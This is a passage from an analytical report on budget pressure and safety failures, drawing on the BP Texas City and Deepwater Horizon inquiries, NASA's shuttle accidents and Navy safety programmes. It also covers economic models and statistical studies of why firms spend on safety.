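Five months after the explosion, the investigators urged BP to set up an independent panel on safety at its five American refineries. BP paid for the panel, and James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired it. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) agreed that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of process safety, and it found serious weaknesses at all five refineries.

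The panel's findings on money were more cautious than those of the federal investigators. It said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld resources from safety to save money, but it believed that BP had not always provided adequate resources. According to Spewing Forth's *Baker Panel Report Blasts BP* (2007), a blog post on the findings, BP claimed that the first statement vindicated it. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported that the panel had found no evidence of intentional scrimping, which is more definite than what the panel said.

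The two inquiries also had different purposes. The panel's terms of reference excluded assigning blame or duplicating the search for the accident's causes, while the federal investigators traced particular cuts to particular failures. The investigators mainly criticized BP's executives for cutting spending without assessing the effect on safety. That criticism doesn't depend on whether anyone intended harm, so the panel's uncertainty about intent doesn't contradict it.

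BP objected to the preliminary findings in October 2006, when a spokesman said the company did not understand the basis for some of them, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. BP also disagreed with parts of the final report but did not elaborate, according to Dittrick (2007) in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, so it is hard to judge whether it had a good answer to the findings about its budget.

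The explosion cost BP far more than the cuts had saved. The NZ Herald reported that the company set aside $1.6 billion for claims, which is nearly 50 times the $33 million cut in 1999. BP also promised to spend $1 billion on Texas City over five years and raised its spending at its other American refineries.

More money did not quickly fix the problems. In October 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, alleged extensive new violations at the refinery. Bresland (2009), then chair of the federal investigators' board, said the allegations strongly suggested that BP did not yet have an effective safety culture. In 2010, BP agreed to pay a $50.6 million penalty and spend at least $500 million more on safety there.

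Before the explosion, OSHA had given BP and Amoco little financial reason to spend more on safety. Merritt (2007), Bresland's predecessor, told Congress in *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* that OSHA had collected $77,860 in fines from the refinery over 20 years, during which ten workers had died. She also said that OSHA had carried out only nine comprehensive process safety inspections nationwide between 1995 and 2005, none at a refinery. After the explosion, OSHA fined BP $21 million, then a record. EHS Today's *BP, OSHA Respond to Texas City Report* says that OSHA planned more than 100 refinery inspections for 2007.

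Merritt saw the same pattern in BP's Alaskan oilfields, where corroded pipelines leaked in 2006. Consultants hired by BP found that executives had set budgets from the top down according to what was affordable, and that the only explicit risk target in managers' contracts was the injury rate. Merritt had not independently checked the consultants' evidence, but the Alaskan case makes it less likely that the trouble at Texas City came only from local managers or from Amoco.

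### Deepwater Horizon

BP's next disaster came on 20 April 2010, when oil and gas burst out of its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig it had hired from Transocean. The accident killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The well was about six weeks behind schedule and $58 million over budget, and each day of drilling cost BP roughly $1 million.

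A presidential commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk while potentially saving time. For example, BP flew a crew to the rig to test the cement meant to seal the well, but sent the crew home without running the test. The test would have cost about $128,000 and taken up to 12 hours. Skipping it saved around $630,000, including the cost of the rig's time. The cement later failed, though the test might not have revealed the flaw.

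The most important error was misreading a test, which had little to do with buying too few of them. Workers ran a pressure test whose results indicated that the well was not sealed, but they explained the results away. Donald Winter, who chaired a National Academies inquiry, told reporters that the decision to "basically disregard" the test results set the course for what followed, according to ENR's *Gulf Oil Spill Report Calls for Revamped Blowout Preventers*. The company's accounts would therefore show the test as spending on assurance, even though it protected nobody.

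The inquiries were cautious about intent:

- BP's own team explicitly left intent aside, along with other legal questions, in BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010).
- The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said in November 2010 that he had seen no case of anyone consciously putting money ahead of safety.
- The commission concluded in January 2011 that many of the risky decisions had clearly saved the companies time and money, "whether purposeful or not".
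- The federal offshore regulator issued its final report that September. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report on Deepwater Horizon Fixes Chief Blame on BP* (2011) describes it as laying most of the blame on BP. The regulator counted decisions to save time or money, made without planning for what might go wrong, among the contributing causes.

A federal judge went further in 2014 and found BP grossly negligent. Bartlit's observation is still plausible, because an engineer on a late project can choose the quicker option at each step, with a reasonable-sounding argument every time, and never see the total risk.

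The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work, and managers from BP and Transocean were on board on the day of the blowout partly to celebrate that record. In another volume of its Macondo report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that BP's policies still focused on production and personal safety, and that individual performance plans lacked process safety measures. BP had received very similar criticism over Texas City three years before the blowout.

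The commission found that the budget of the offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had reached its lowest point in 1996, just as deepwater drilling was expanding. A 2010 government review counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or about 55 facilities each, while five inspectors covered 23 facilities on the Pacific coast. The agency also collected the government's revenue from oil leases, which gave it a conflict of interest similar to the one at the Atomic Energy Commission. The government broke up the agency after the spill.

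### Plants that cut and had no accident

All these inquiries began with an accident. Suppose that 60 of 100 refineries make deep cuts and that five of the 100 later explode. Even if the cuts made no difference, investigators would on average find deep cuts at three of the five. Each report could describe the cuts accurately and still give the false impression that the cuts had raised the risk.

Many refineries ran with fewer people than Texas City. In 1994 consultants told Amoco that it would have to cut staff by 18% at Texas City and at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, to match the leanest quarter of the industry. Low staffing evidently doesn't lead to disaster everywhere, perhaps because the lean refineries had newer equipment or better maintenance.

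The Baker panel's findings allow a crude comparison within BP. The panel found a positive, trusting environment at Cherry Point in Washington and, in general, at Carson in California, but not at Texas City, Whiting or Toledo in Ohio. BP already owned the latter three when it ordered the 25% cut in 1999, while Cherry Point and Carson belonged to another company, ARCO, until 2000. This is what one would expect if the cuts had damaged trust between workers and managers. But the comparison covers only five refineries, ARCO may have been cutting its own costs, and the differences in culture could predate the order. Trust is also only an indirect sign of safety.

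Better evidence would come from comparing leaks at refineries whose equipment was in similar condition before some of them made cuts. Leaks are common enough for a change to show up within a year or two, whereas a change in the number of explosions might take decades to show up. BP was well placed to make this comparison after 1999, because Texas City had applied almost the full cut and at least one other refinery had refused to.

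## Accident investigations of budget pressure at NASA

NASA's budget and staffing records are public and go back decades, so investigators could trace cuts made long before an accident. The agency lost two space shuttles 17 years apart, which gives a rough test of whether the reforms after the first accident lasted. Between the two accidents, it ran a series of deliberately low-cost robotic missions, in which a failure wasted money but killed no one.

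### Challenger and the silent safety staff

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas leaked through. The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had recommended a delay because they feared the effect of cold weather on the rings. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected.

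Nobody invited a safety engineer to the teleconference on the evening before Challenger's launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) heard many hours of testimony without any witness mentioning NASA's safety staff. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

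The safety staff had been larger during the Apollo Moon programme. According to press reports in 1986, NASA's safety and quality staff had fallen by about 70% since 1970. Its total workforce shrank by roughly 30% over the same period, so on these figures the safety share of staff fell by more than half. The commission thought managers had cut these jobs because they expected "routine" flights to need less checking. At the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, safety staff fell while the number of flights rose. The faster schedule also left less time for training and too few spare parts for the shuttles.

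The staff who remained missed strong evidence. O-rings in the type of joint that failed had been damaged on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the next 16. Marshall's quality director said that once someone assembled the data, the trend "just jumps off the page".

Some of the failures had little to do with staff numbers. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson centre proposed ending a requirement to report certain safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers, because he thought it was unproductive. A safety test, whose cost an assurance count would include, may also have caused much of the O-ring damage. Technicians checked the joints for leaks with compressed air, and when they raised the pressure, the air sometimes blew holes in the protective putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings.

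### A safety office without its own money

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with enough staff, independence from the programmes it oversaw, and direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created a headquarters safety office under an associate administrator who reported to the head of the agency. But each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director, so the new office didn't get direct authority.

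The centres' safety organisations also relied on funding from the projects they checked. According to GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990), over 90% of their roughly $124 million for fiscal 1990 came from those projects and the headquarters offices that supervised the projects. Safety officials at Johnson said the space station project had significantly underfunded their work and had refused a request for more money.

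NASA defended the arrangement, arguing that project managers should be responsible for safety and that a central budget would encourage them to leave it to someone else. Safety managers at the Goddard centre agreed and reported no funding problems. GAO found no case in which the arrangement had made the safety staff less effective, but still recommended a central budget because of the risk.

These figures also give a rough estimate of safety's share of NASA's R&D budget. The $124 million was 1% of the $12.3 billion budget. Total planned spending on safety, reliability and quality was over $500 million, or about 4%, most of it for contractors' own checks. The 1% is close to a narrow count and the 4% to an assurance count, though the 4% probably leaves out many tests that engineers ran as part of development. Moving control of the $124 million to the headquarters safety office would not have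 changed either percentage.

### Faster, better, cheaper

Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, wanted to replace a few large robotic spacecraft with many small ones. Small teams working under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper" built spacecraft in a few years, with fewer instruments, backups and reviews. Some would fail, but NASA could accept losing a small spacecraft.

Howard McCurdy, a scholar of space policy, counted 16 such missions, of which ten succeeded and six failed, four of them in 1999. In September of that year, Mars Climate Orbiter flew too close to the planet and was lost. Software from its builder, Lockheed Martin, gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-seconds, but NASA's navigation software read the figures as newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect by a factor of about 4.5.

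Mars Polar Lander disappeared in December. Its engines probably shut down about 40 metres above the surface because the software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing. Nobody can be sure, because the project had saved money by leaving out equipment to send data during the descent.

An independent review led by Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, concluded in 2000 that the project behind Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander had been underfunded by at least 30%. NASA had tried to develop the two spacecraft for about what it had spent developing Mars Pathfinder, a single lander that succeeded in 1997.

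Defenders of the approach compare the number of successes with the total cost. Dan Ward, a US Air Force officer, pointed out in 2010 that all 16 missions together had cost less than Cassini, a traditional mission to Saturn that cost about $3.3 billion. The average cost per success, including the failures, was therefore less than $330 million for the ten successes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cassini, which carried many more instruments and studied Saturn for 13 years.

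The same reasoning can show when extra spending on reliability is worthwhile:

*successes per dollar = chance of success ÷ cost of a mission*

The 16 missions had a success rate of 62.5%. If each had cost 30% more, the success rate would have needed to exceed 81% (62.5% × 1.3) to produce more successes per dollar. Young's team could therefore be right that the Mars project needed more money even if the programme overall was good value. A fairly cheap test might have caught the mistakes that caused the two Mars failures, so a small amount of extra spending on such tests could have helped more than a 30% increase across all missions.

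This defence applies only where failures are acceptable, so it doesn't cover a spacecraft with a crew. But the shuttle program was also under pressure to do more with less money.

### Columbia and a decade of cuts

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing, and the hole let in hot gas during re-entry.

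The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) estimates that the shuttle programme's purchasing power fell by about 40% over a decade, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. The shuttle lost more partly because the White House budget office insisted in 1994 that any cost overruns on the International Space Station come out of the human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. In fiscal 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

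The size of the fall depends on the starting year. The board's tables show the shuttle's budget falling from $4,053 million in 1993 to $3,270 million in 2002. The fall is about 32% after adjusting with the inflation figures the board used for NASA's whole budget. The board's chart starts in 1991, when the budget was higher, which may explain the difference. Congress also cancelled a new rocket motor in 1994, so not all of the reduction came from operating existing shuttles.

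The shuttle workforce shrank even more:

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

NASA had one employee for every seven contractor employees in 1993 and one for every nine in 2002. The shuttle flew seven times in 1993 and five times in 2002, so workers per flight fell by only about 19%.

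In 1996 NASA gave most shuttle operations to United Space Alliance, a company owned by two of NASA's main contractors. The company took over many safety inspections from NASA employees. It could keep 35% of any money it saved, but had to meet safety conditions to earn performance fees. NASA moved from what it called "oversight", which meant inspecting the work directly, to "insight", which relied more on reviews and statistics. It cut mandatory inspections by more than half.

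Outside experts gave NASA mixed advice. A 1995 committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommended a smaller safety organisation. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". Yet in 1996 the panel found that the new contract had not created unacceptable risks. By early 2000 NASA's leaders had accepted that the staff cuts had gone too far, and they started hiring again.

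The shuttle's record made the cuts look safer than they were. It flew 87 missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents without losing a crew. Even if each flight had a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would be about 17% (0.98^87), so the record was weak evidence that the risk was low.

### How the Navy separates safety from schedules

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) compared NASA with two US Navy programmes. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the reactors on warships, had run them for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, which the Navy set up after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, certifies that submarines can withstand flooding.

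In both, technical experts own the safety requirements and have funding separate from the programme's. A manager who is late or over budget can't waive a requirement without the experts' approval, and a separate group checks that the programme has complied. Naval Reactors also encourages staff to report disagreements. If nobody objects to a decision, managers are supposed to look for weaknesses in it themselves.

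NASA's shuttle programme controlled the requirements, could waive them and decided how much safety work to "buy" from each centre. By 2003 it had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. One official at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety, so he was sometimes supposed to independently assess his own work.

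The board's third example was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks for the US Air Force whether rockets are ready to launch. The launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Different rockets and bigger budgets may explain part of that gap.

The Navy comparison has weaknesses too. The board chose programmes for their good records, so it could not tell whether other organisations had the same structure and failed anyway. Submarine reactors are also a more settled technology than the shuttle was. Strict naval standards don't suit every project, and they slowed reactor safety research when one of Rickover's former aides applied them there.

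Independence also costs money. The Aerospace Corporation had about 3,200 employees and the equivalent of a $500 million budget. The board compared how the Navy and NASA organised their programmes, not what share of their budgets they spent on safety, so the comparison can't show whether the Navy succeeded with a similar share. But it gives a plausible reason why two organisations with the same share could get different results, which is that inspectors are more effective when they can stop a launch than when they can only write a memo to the manager paying for the inspection.

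### Budget or culture

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the launch as the result of a gradual process she called the "normalization of deviance". Engineers find damage that the design did not allow for, study it and decide that the shuttle can tolerate it. They then come to expect that damage, and when slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with the earlier damage instead of the original design. Each step seems reasonable, and nobody has to break a rule. On her account, managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

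Before one flight in 1985, engineers predicted that hot gas would erode an O-ring in the booster's nozzle by no more than 0.070 inches, but it eroded by 0.171 inches. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center formally restricted the next six flights, then waived the restriction each time, and did not tell senior managers about the restriction.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), managers came to treat damage from foam falling off the shuttle's fuel tank as a maintenance problem. Foam had come off the same part of the tank as in the Columbia accident on about 10% of the flights with usable pictures. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster, but managers gave the event a lower classification than earlier ones and let two more shuttles fly, the second of them Columbia, before fixing the problem.

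Vaughan helped write the board's comparison of the two accidents, so its agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. The theory is also easier to apply after an accident than before one. NASA had accepted thousands of deviations, most of which never harmed anyone, and it could never have launched a shuttle if engineers had treated every one as a warning.

Decisions made during Columbia's flight suggest that money was not the immediate problem. Engineers who had seen the foam strike asked for the military to photograph the wing, and managers turned them down. The managers wanted the engineers to show that the pictures were necessary, which was hard to do without them. The engineers also estimated the damage with a computer model, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for.

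The House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004) records a hearing held in September 2003. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, argued that "a blank check to NASA" would not have changed how managers handled the request for pictures. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the investigation, replied to another member that the board had not measured how much each cause contributed, but that "constrained and squeezed budgets" were one of the causes.

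Both could be right, because years of tight budgets helped shape the culture. Managers who had to meet a schedule with fewer people had a reason to classify foam as routine, since classifying it as serious could ground the fleet. Reorganisation also removed experience. The analysts who misused the computer model had recently taken over the work from a more experienced team in California, and NASA had predicted that the move would increase risk.

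NASA's recovery from the Challenger accident cost about $12 billion, including a replacement orbiter, and the agency gave its safety organisations more resources. But in 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, it set out to cut shuttle costs by 3–5% a year, partly because of a perception that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission, which had investigated the accident. The safety staff had little power to resist the cuts because the programmes still controlled most of their funding.

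The evidence therefore supports independence more strongly than any particular level of spending. However, as with the refineries, the investigators did not study programmes that made similar cuts and had no accident.

### Staffing and warnings in 2025 and 2026

After Columbia, NASA first set up an engineering and safety centre in Virginia, which Gehman told the House Committee on Science did not exactly match what the board had recommended. NASA eventually gave engineers and safety officials outside each programme formal "technical authority" over safety requirements.

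Cuts in 2025 put the newer system under strain. NASA expected about 3,900 employees, roughly a fifth of its workforce, to leave through that year's voluntary resignation programme. NASA doesn't appear to have published how many of them worked on safety. In July 2025 hundreds of current and former employees signed the Voyager Declaration, a letter protesting, among other things, changes to technical authority made for reasons other than safety.

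*NASA rushed engineers out of their labs* (Eisner, 2026) reports employees' complaints that abrupt relocations lost them staff and equipment they need to build spacecraft. *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard's Mission* (Cartier, 2026) reports that job losses and the rapid consolidation of buildings have compromised the Goddard centre's ability to manage future missions safely and successfully. Goddard mainly builds robotic spacecraft, so the direct danger is to missions rather than crews.

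The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has concentrated on human spaceflight. In April 2025 it warned that the International Space Station was entering the riskiest period of its life, citing a budget shortfall as well as ageing equipment. In October 2026 it said it would recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for Artemis IV, a mission to land astronauts on the Moon, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026). SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026) links the panel's concern to how much refuelling the lander needs. The number of refuelling flights depends on the mission's design, so more safety staff would not reduce it. The panel can recommend a different design, but it has no power to stop the launch.

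## Theory and statistical tests of what makes firms spend on safety

Accident investigators can trace how a budget cut contributed to a particular failure, but they can't show how a typical firm decides what to spend on safety. Economists have studied this with models in which a firm weighs the cost of precautions against the losses it expects, and with statistics on large numbers of firms, most of which never had a disaster.

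### How much a firm would choose to spend

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, sets out a simple model. A firm spends *x* on precautions, which lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident. It chooses the *x* that minimises its total expected cost:

*x + p(x) × the loss the firm would pay*

Suppose that a plant could cause an accident with $10 billion of harm, and that the chance of one in any year is:

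*p(x) = 0.01 × e^(−x/50)*

Here *x* is in millions of dollars a year. With no precautions the chance is 1%, and each extra $50 million cuts it by about 63%. The firm goes on spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar, which gives (with the loss also in millions):

*x = 50 × ln(loss ÷ 5,000)*

If the firm must pay the full $10 billion, it spends $50 million × ln 2, or about $35 million a year, and the chance of an accident halves to 0.5%. This is also the best amount for society, because the firm pays for all the harm it might cause.

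But a firm can't pay more than it owns. A judgment-proof firm is one whose assets are smaller than the harm it could do, and the loss in its calculation stops at the value of those assets:

| Most the firm could pay | Yearly safety spending | Chance of an accident | Spending plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $35 million | 0.50% | $85 million |
| $6 billion | $9 million | 0.83% | $92 million |
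| $4 billion | nothing | 1.00% | $100 million |

In this example, a firm with less than $5 billion of assets saves less than a dollar from even its first dollar of precautions. A company with $4 billion of assets therefore does best by spending nothing on precautions, even though it is large by most standards and an accident would wipe it out.

Anything else that reduces the expected payment has the same effect. A firm with $10 billion of assets will also spend nothing if victims win compensation only half the time, or if its managers believe the accident is half as likely as it is. BP paid more than $65 billion for the Deepwater Horizon disaster and survived, so a shortage of assets doesn't explain the risks it took. It more likely took them because its managers underestimated the danger or because their bonuses depended on costs.

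The model also shows why higher spending doesn't necessarily mean greater safety. If precautions worked five times as well, so that the 50 in the formula became 10, the best amount to spend would fall from $35 million to $23 million, and the chance of an accident would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%.

The form of liability also affects how much a firm spends on safety. So far the firm has paid whenever it caused harm, which lawyers call strict liability. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Suppose that courts demand $35 million a year of precautions. The firm with $4 billion of assets can spend that and owe nothing, or spend nothing and face an expected loss of $40 million, so it takes the precautions. If its assets were below about $3.5 billion, spending nothing would be cheaper. Shavell shows that a negligence rule generally works better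 than strict liability for firms with limited assets, but the court must know how much care is right for a refinery or a reactor.

### Adding regulation and insurance

A regulator can order precautions before anyone is hurt, so a firm's assets don't limit its incentive to take them. But the regulator often knows less about the plant than the owner does. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four things that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits familiar hazards where the victim is identifiable and the firm can pay, while regulation suits rare disasters and harms that victims can't trace to a cause.

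Most safety-critical industries use both liability and regulation, and Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives a reason, which is that each can partly fill the other's gaps. Suppose a regulator who can't tell plants apart makes every owner spend at least $20 million. The owner with $4 billion of assets raises its spending from nothing to $20 million, while an owner that could pay for the whole accident still spends $35 million because it remains liable. Under regulation alone, both owners would spend $20 million.

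A firm that follows the rules also doesn't have to pay for the harm it may still cause, so it may enter a dangerous business that it would avoid if it had to pay.

Compulsory insurance can correct this if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. In the example, a fair premium for $10 billion of cover is $100 million a year with no precautions and $50 million with $35 million of precautions, so the firm gains by taking them. If the insurer can't observe them, it charges the same premium either way and the firm has no reason to take any care. Shavell expects insurers to be better at checking equipment than at judging how well a utility trains its operators.

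Few judgment-proof firms would voluntarily buy full insurance. For the firm with $6 billion of assets, precautions and expected losses come to about $59 million a year without insurance and $85 million with it. Most of the $26 million difference would pay for harm that the firm could otherwise leave uncompensated.

### Nuclear liability and peer inspection

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor owners to insure the public against accidents and caps their liability. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the required coverage at about $660 million. By 2024 the coverage had grown to roughly $16 billion. Each site buys $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor.

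Even the American limit of $16 billion might not cover a major accident. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion, or about $190 billion. Compensation and decontamination made up about $120 billion of that, more than seven times the American limit. This figure excludes the cost of dismantling the plant, which is the owner's own loss.

The limit also weakens the incentive for the individual owner. A company whose reactor had a severe accident would contribute the same $166 million as a company whose reactor ran safely. An owner's main financial reason to prevent an accident is the potential loss of its own plant. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the clean-up cost about $1 billion and the owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months.

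Reactor owners have a reason to watch one another because they share the bill for an accident. A worse threat is that one company's accident could lead the government to restrict or close everyone's reactors. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit and grade each plant about every two years. INPO shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. This partly solves the problem Shavell describes, in which an insurer can't observe how much care a firm takes, because experienced operators can judge training and discipline as well as equipment.

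*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned outages fell after Three Mile Island. Most of these outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which strains the equipment. Federal oversight became stricter in the same years, so the fall can't be credited to INPO alone. INPO has no power to close a plant. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect, and the real change came after the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty.

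### Customers, competitors and past accidents

Customers can reward a safe company only if they can recognise one. The average airline studied in *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) had a fatal accident about once every six years, so a passenger might need decades of records to notice that one airline was twice as dangerous as another. The economist Ian Savage argues that profit-seeking airlines should in theory offer different levels of safety at different prices, but that market failures leave mainstream airlines with little difference in safety and little open competition over it.

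Reputation is a stronger incentive for safety when the customer is another company. An airline employs engineers who can inspect the aircraft it buys, and it can cancel orders. Even then, customers usually punish a manufacturer only after an accident, as happened to Boeing with the 737 MAX.

Accidents also raise spending through the law. Governments rewrote the rules for drugs after thalidomide and for reactors after Three Mile Island, and the new rules applied to every firm, however careful. In the model, an accident elsewhere should change a firm's spending only if it reveals that the risk is greater than the firm had thought, but in practice an industry's spending depends partly on which disasters it happens to have had. Other countries may also fail to learn from an accident. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, reports that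 after a nuclear accident, people in other countries commonly say they don't build their reactors that way.

Stricter scrutiny seems to have improved safety somewhat. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that American reactors that waited longer for their operating licences later had fewer reportable safety events, and the relationship holds after many statistical controls. If the regulator spent longest on the plants it was most worried about, the comparison would understate the benefit, because those plants started out less safe. But local opposition may also have lengthened reviews, and the finding can't show whether the extra safety was worth the delay.

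### When the firm is short of money

Real firms may fail to fund precautions that would pay for themselves, although the basic model assumes they always find the money. Maintenance is easy to postpone when cash is short, because it costs money now and prevents losses years later.

Rose tested this on 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the accidents couldn't have caused the low profit. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, and how much it flew abroad or in Alaska. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the early-1980s accident rate, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

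The estimate is imprecise and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which counts against the alternative explanation that some airlines have good managers who produce both profits and safety.

The relationship was strongest among the smaller airlines, where the same rise in margin went with about 14–19% fewer accidents. Among the largest airlines, it had no clear effect. Rose suggests that the FAA may have watched the large airlines more closely, or that those airlines could borrow more easily when profits fell. If closer inspection is the reason, regulation keeps safety spending above some minimum in bad years.

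Rose found a similar pattern in reports of hazardous incidents that did not lead to accidents, though this data depends on what airlines choose to report. International flights had almost no reported incidents, which is hard to believe. More profitable large airlines reported more incidents, perhaps because they were more candid.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested whether a firm's debt affects ordinary workplace injuries, which are common enough to measure well. They matched government injury records from about 25,000 workplaces to the accounts of 2,251 firms for 2002–2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher. Current injuries were unrelated to future debt, so injuries probably did not cause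 the debt.

Debt could still be a sign of some other trouble, so Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, firms with large debts about to fall due had to find the cash to repay them.
- Swings in the oil price changed the cash available to oil companies, including for their workplaces outside the oil business.

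Each test compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Injuries generally moved in the opposite direction to cash. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in cash flow would cut injuries by about 8–12%. The oil test covers only 19 firms, but a rival explanation would have to explain the same pattern in three unrelated events.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small, that it didn't compare each firm with itself over time, and that a firm can save money in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. Their own data are limited because they measure injuries, and money may affect falls and strains differently from explosions. The Texas City refinery's injury rate reached a record low the year before it exploded.

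### When reliability earns money

If tight budgets make firms less safe, nuclear plants should have become less safe when they were exposed to competition. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Regulators had allowed the utilities to charge customers enough to cover their costs, but the new owners had to sell electricity at the market price, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety.

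Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared sold reactors with unsold ones, before and after the sales. Fires, enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and malfunctions that forced a sudden change of power all fell at the sold plants relative to the others, though the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Output rose at the same time. Hausman cites Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, for an increase of 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

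The improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method and found a much smaller effect on malfunctions. The effect was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The safest reading is that competition didn't noticeably worsen safety and may have improved it.

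The likely reason is that a reactor costs a great deal to build and little to run, so its owner wants it running all the time. At a hypothetical price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that stops for a month loses about $29 million in sales. Many of the faults that stop a reactor can also lead to an accident, so an owner who prevents them to protect income also makes the plant safer.

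Adding losses from breakdowns to the model shows how strong this motive can be. Suppose that breakdowns would cost the firm $60 million a year in lost sales if it took no precautions, and that this loss shrinks with safety spending at the same rate as the accident risk. The firm with $4 billion of assets, which spent nothing in the model without breakdowns, now spends $35 million. It would spend the same amount if it had no breakdowns but had to pay the full cost of an accident.

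The motive covers only precautions that also keep the plant running. An evacuation plan or a thicker containment building prevents no breakdowns, so an owner interested only in sales would neglect both. Hausman adds that the result depends on a regulator able to close an unsafe plant, because the threat of closure makes many safety problems expensive for the owner. The result may also not hold at a plant near the end of its life, where repairs have little time to pay for themselves. Data on small events cannot show directly whether the risk of a catastrophe changed.

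### When other people bear the harm

Texas oil producers provide the closest test of the judgment-proof problem. In the late 1990s, about 60% of them had revenue below roughly $250,000 a year. When a well ran dry, a producer could go bankrupt and leave the state to plug it. An unplugged well can leak into groundwater.

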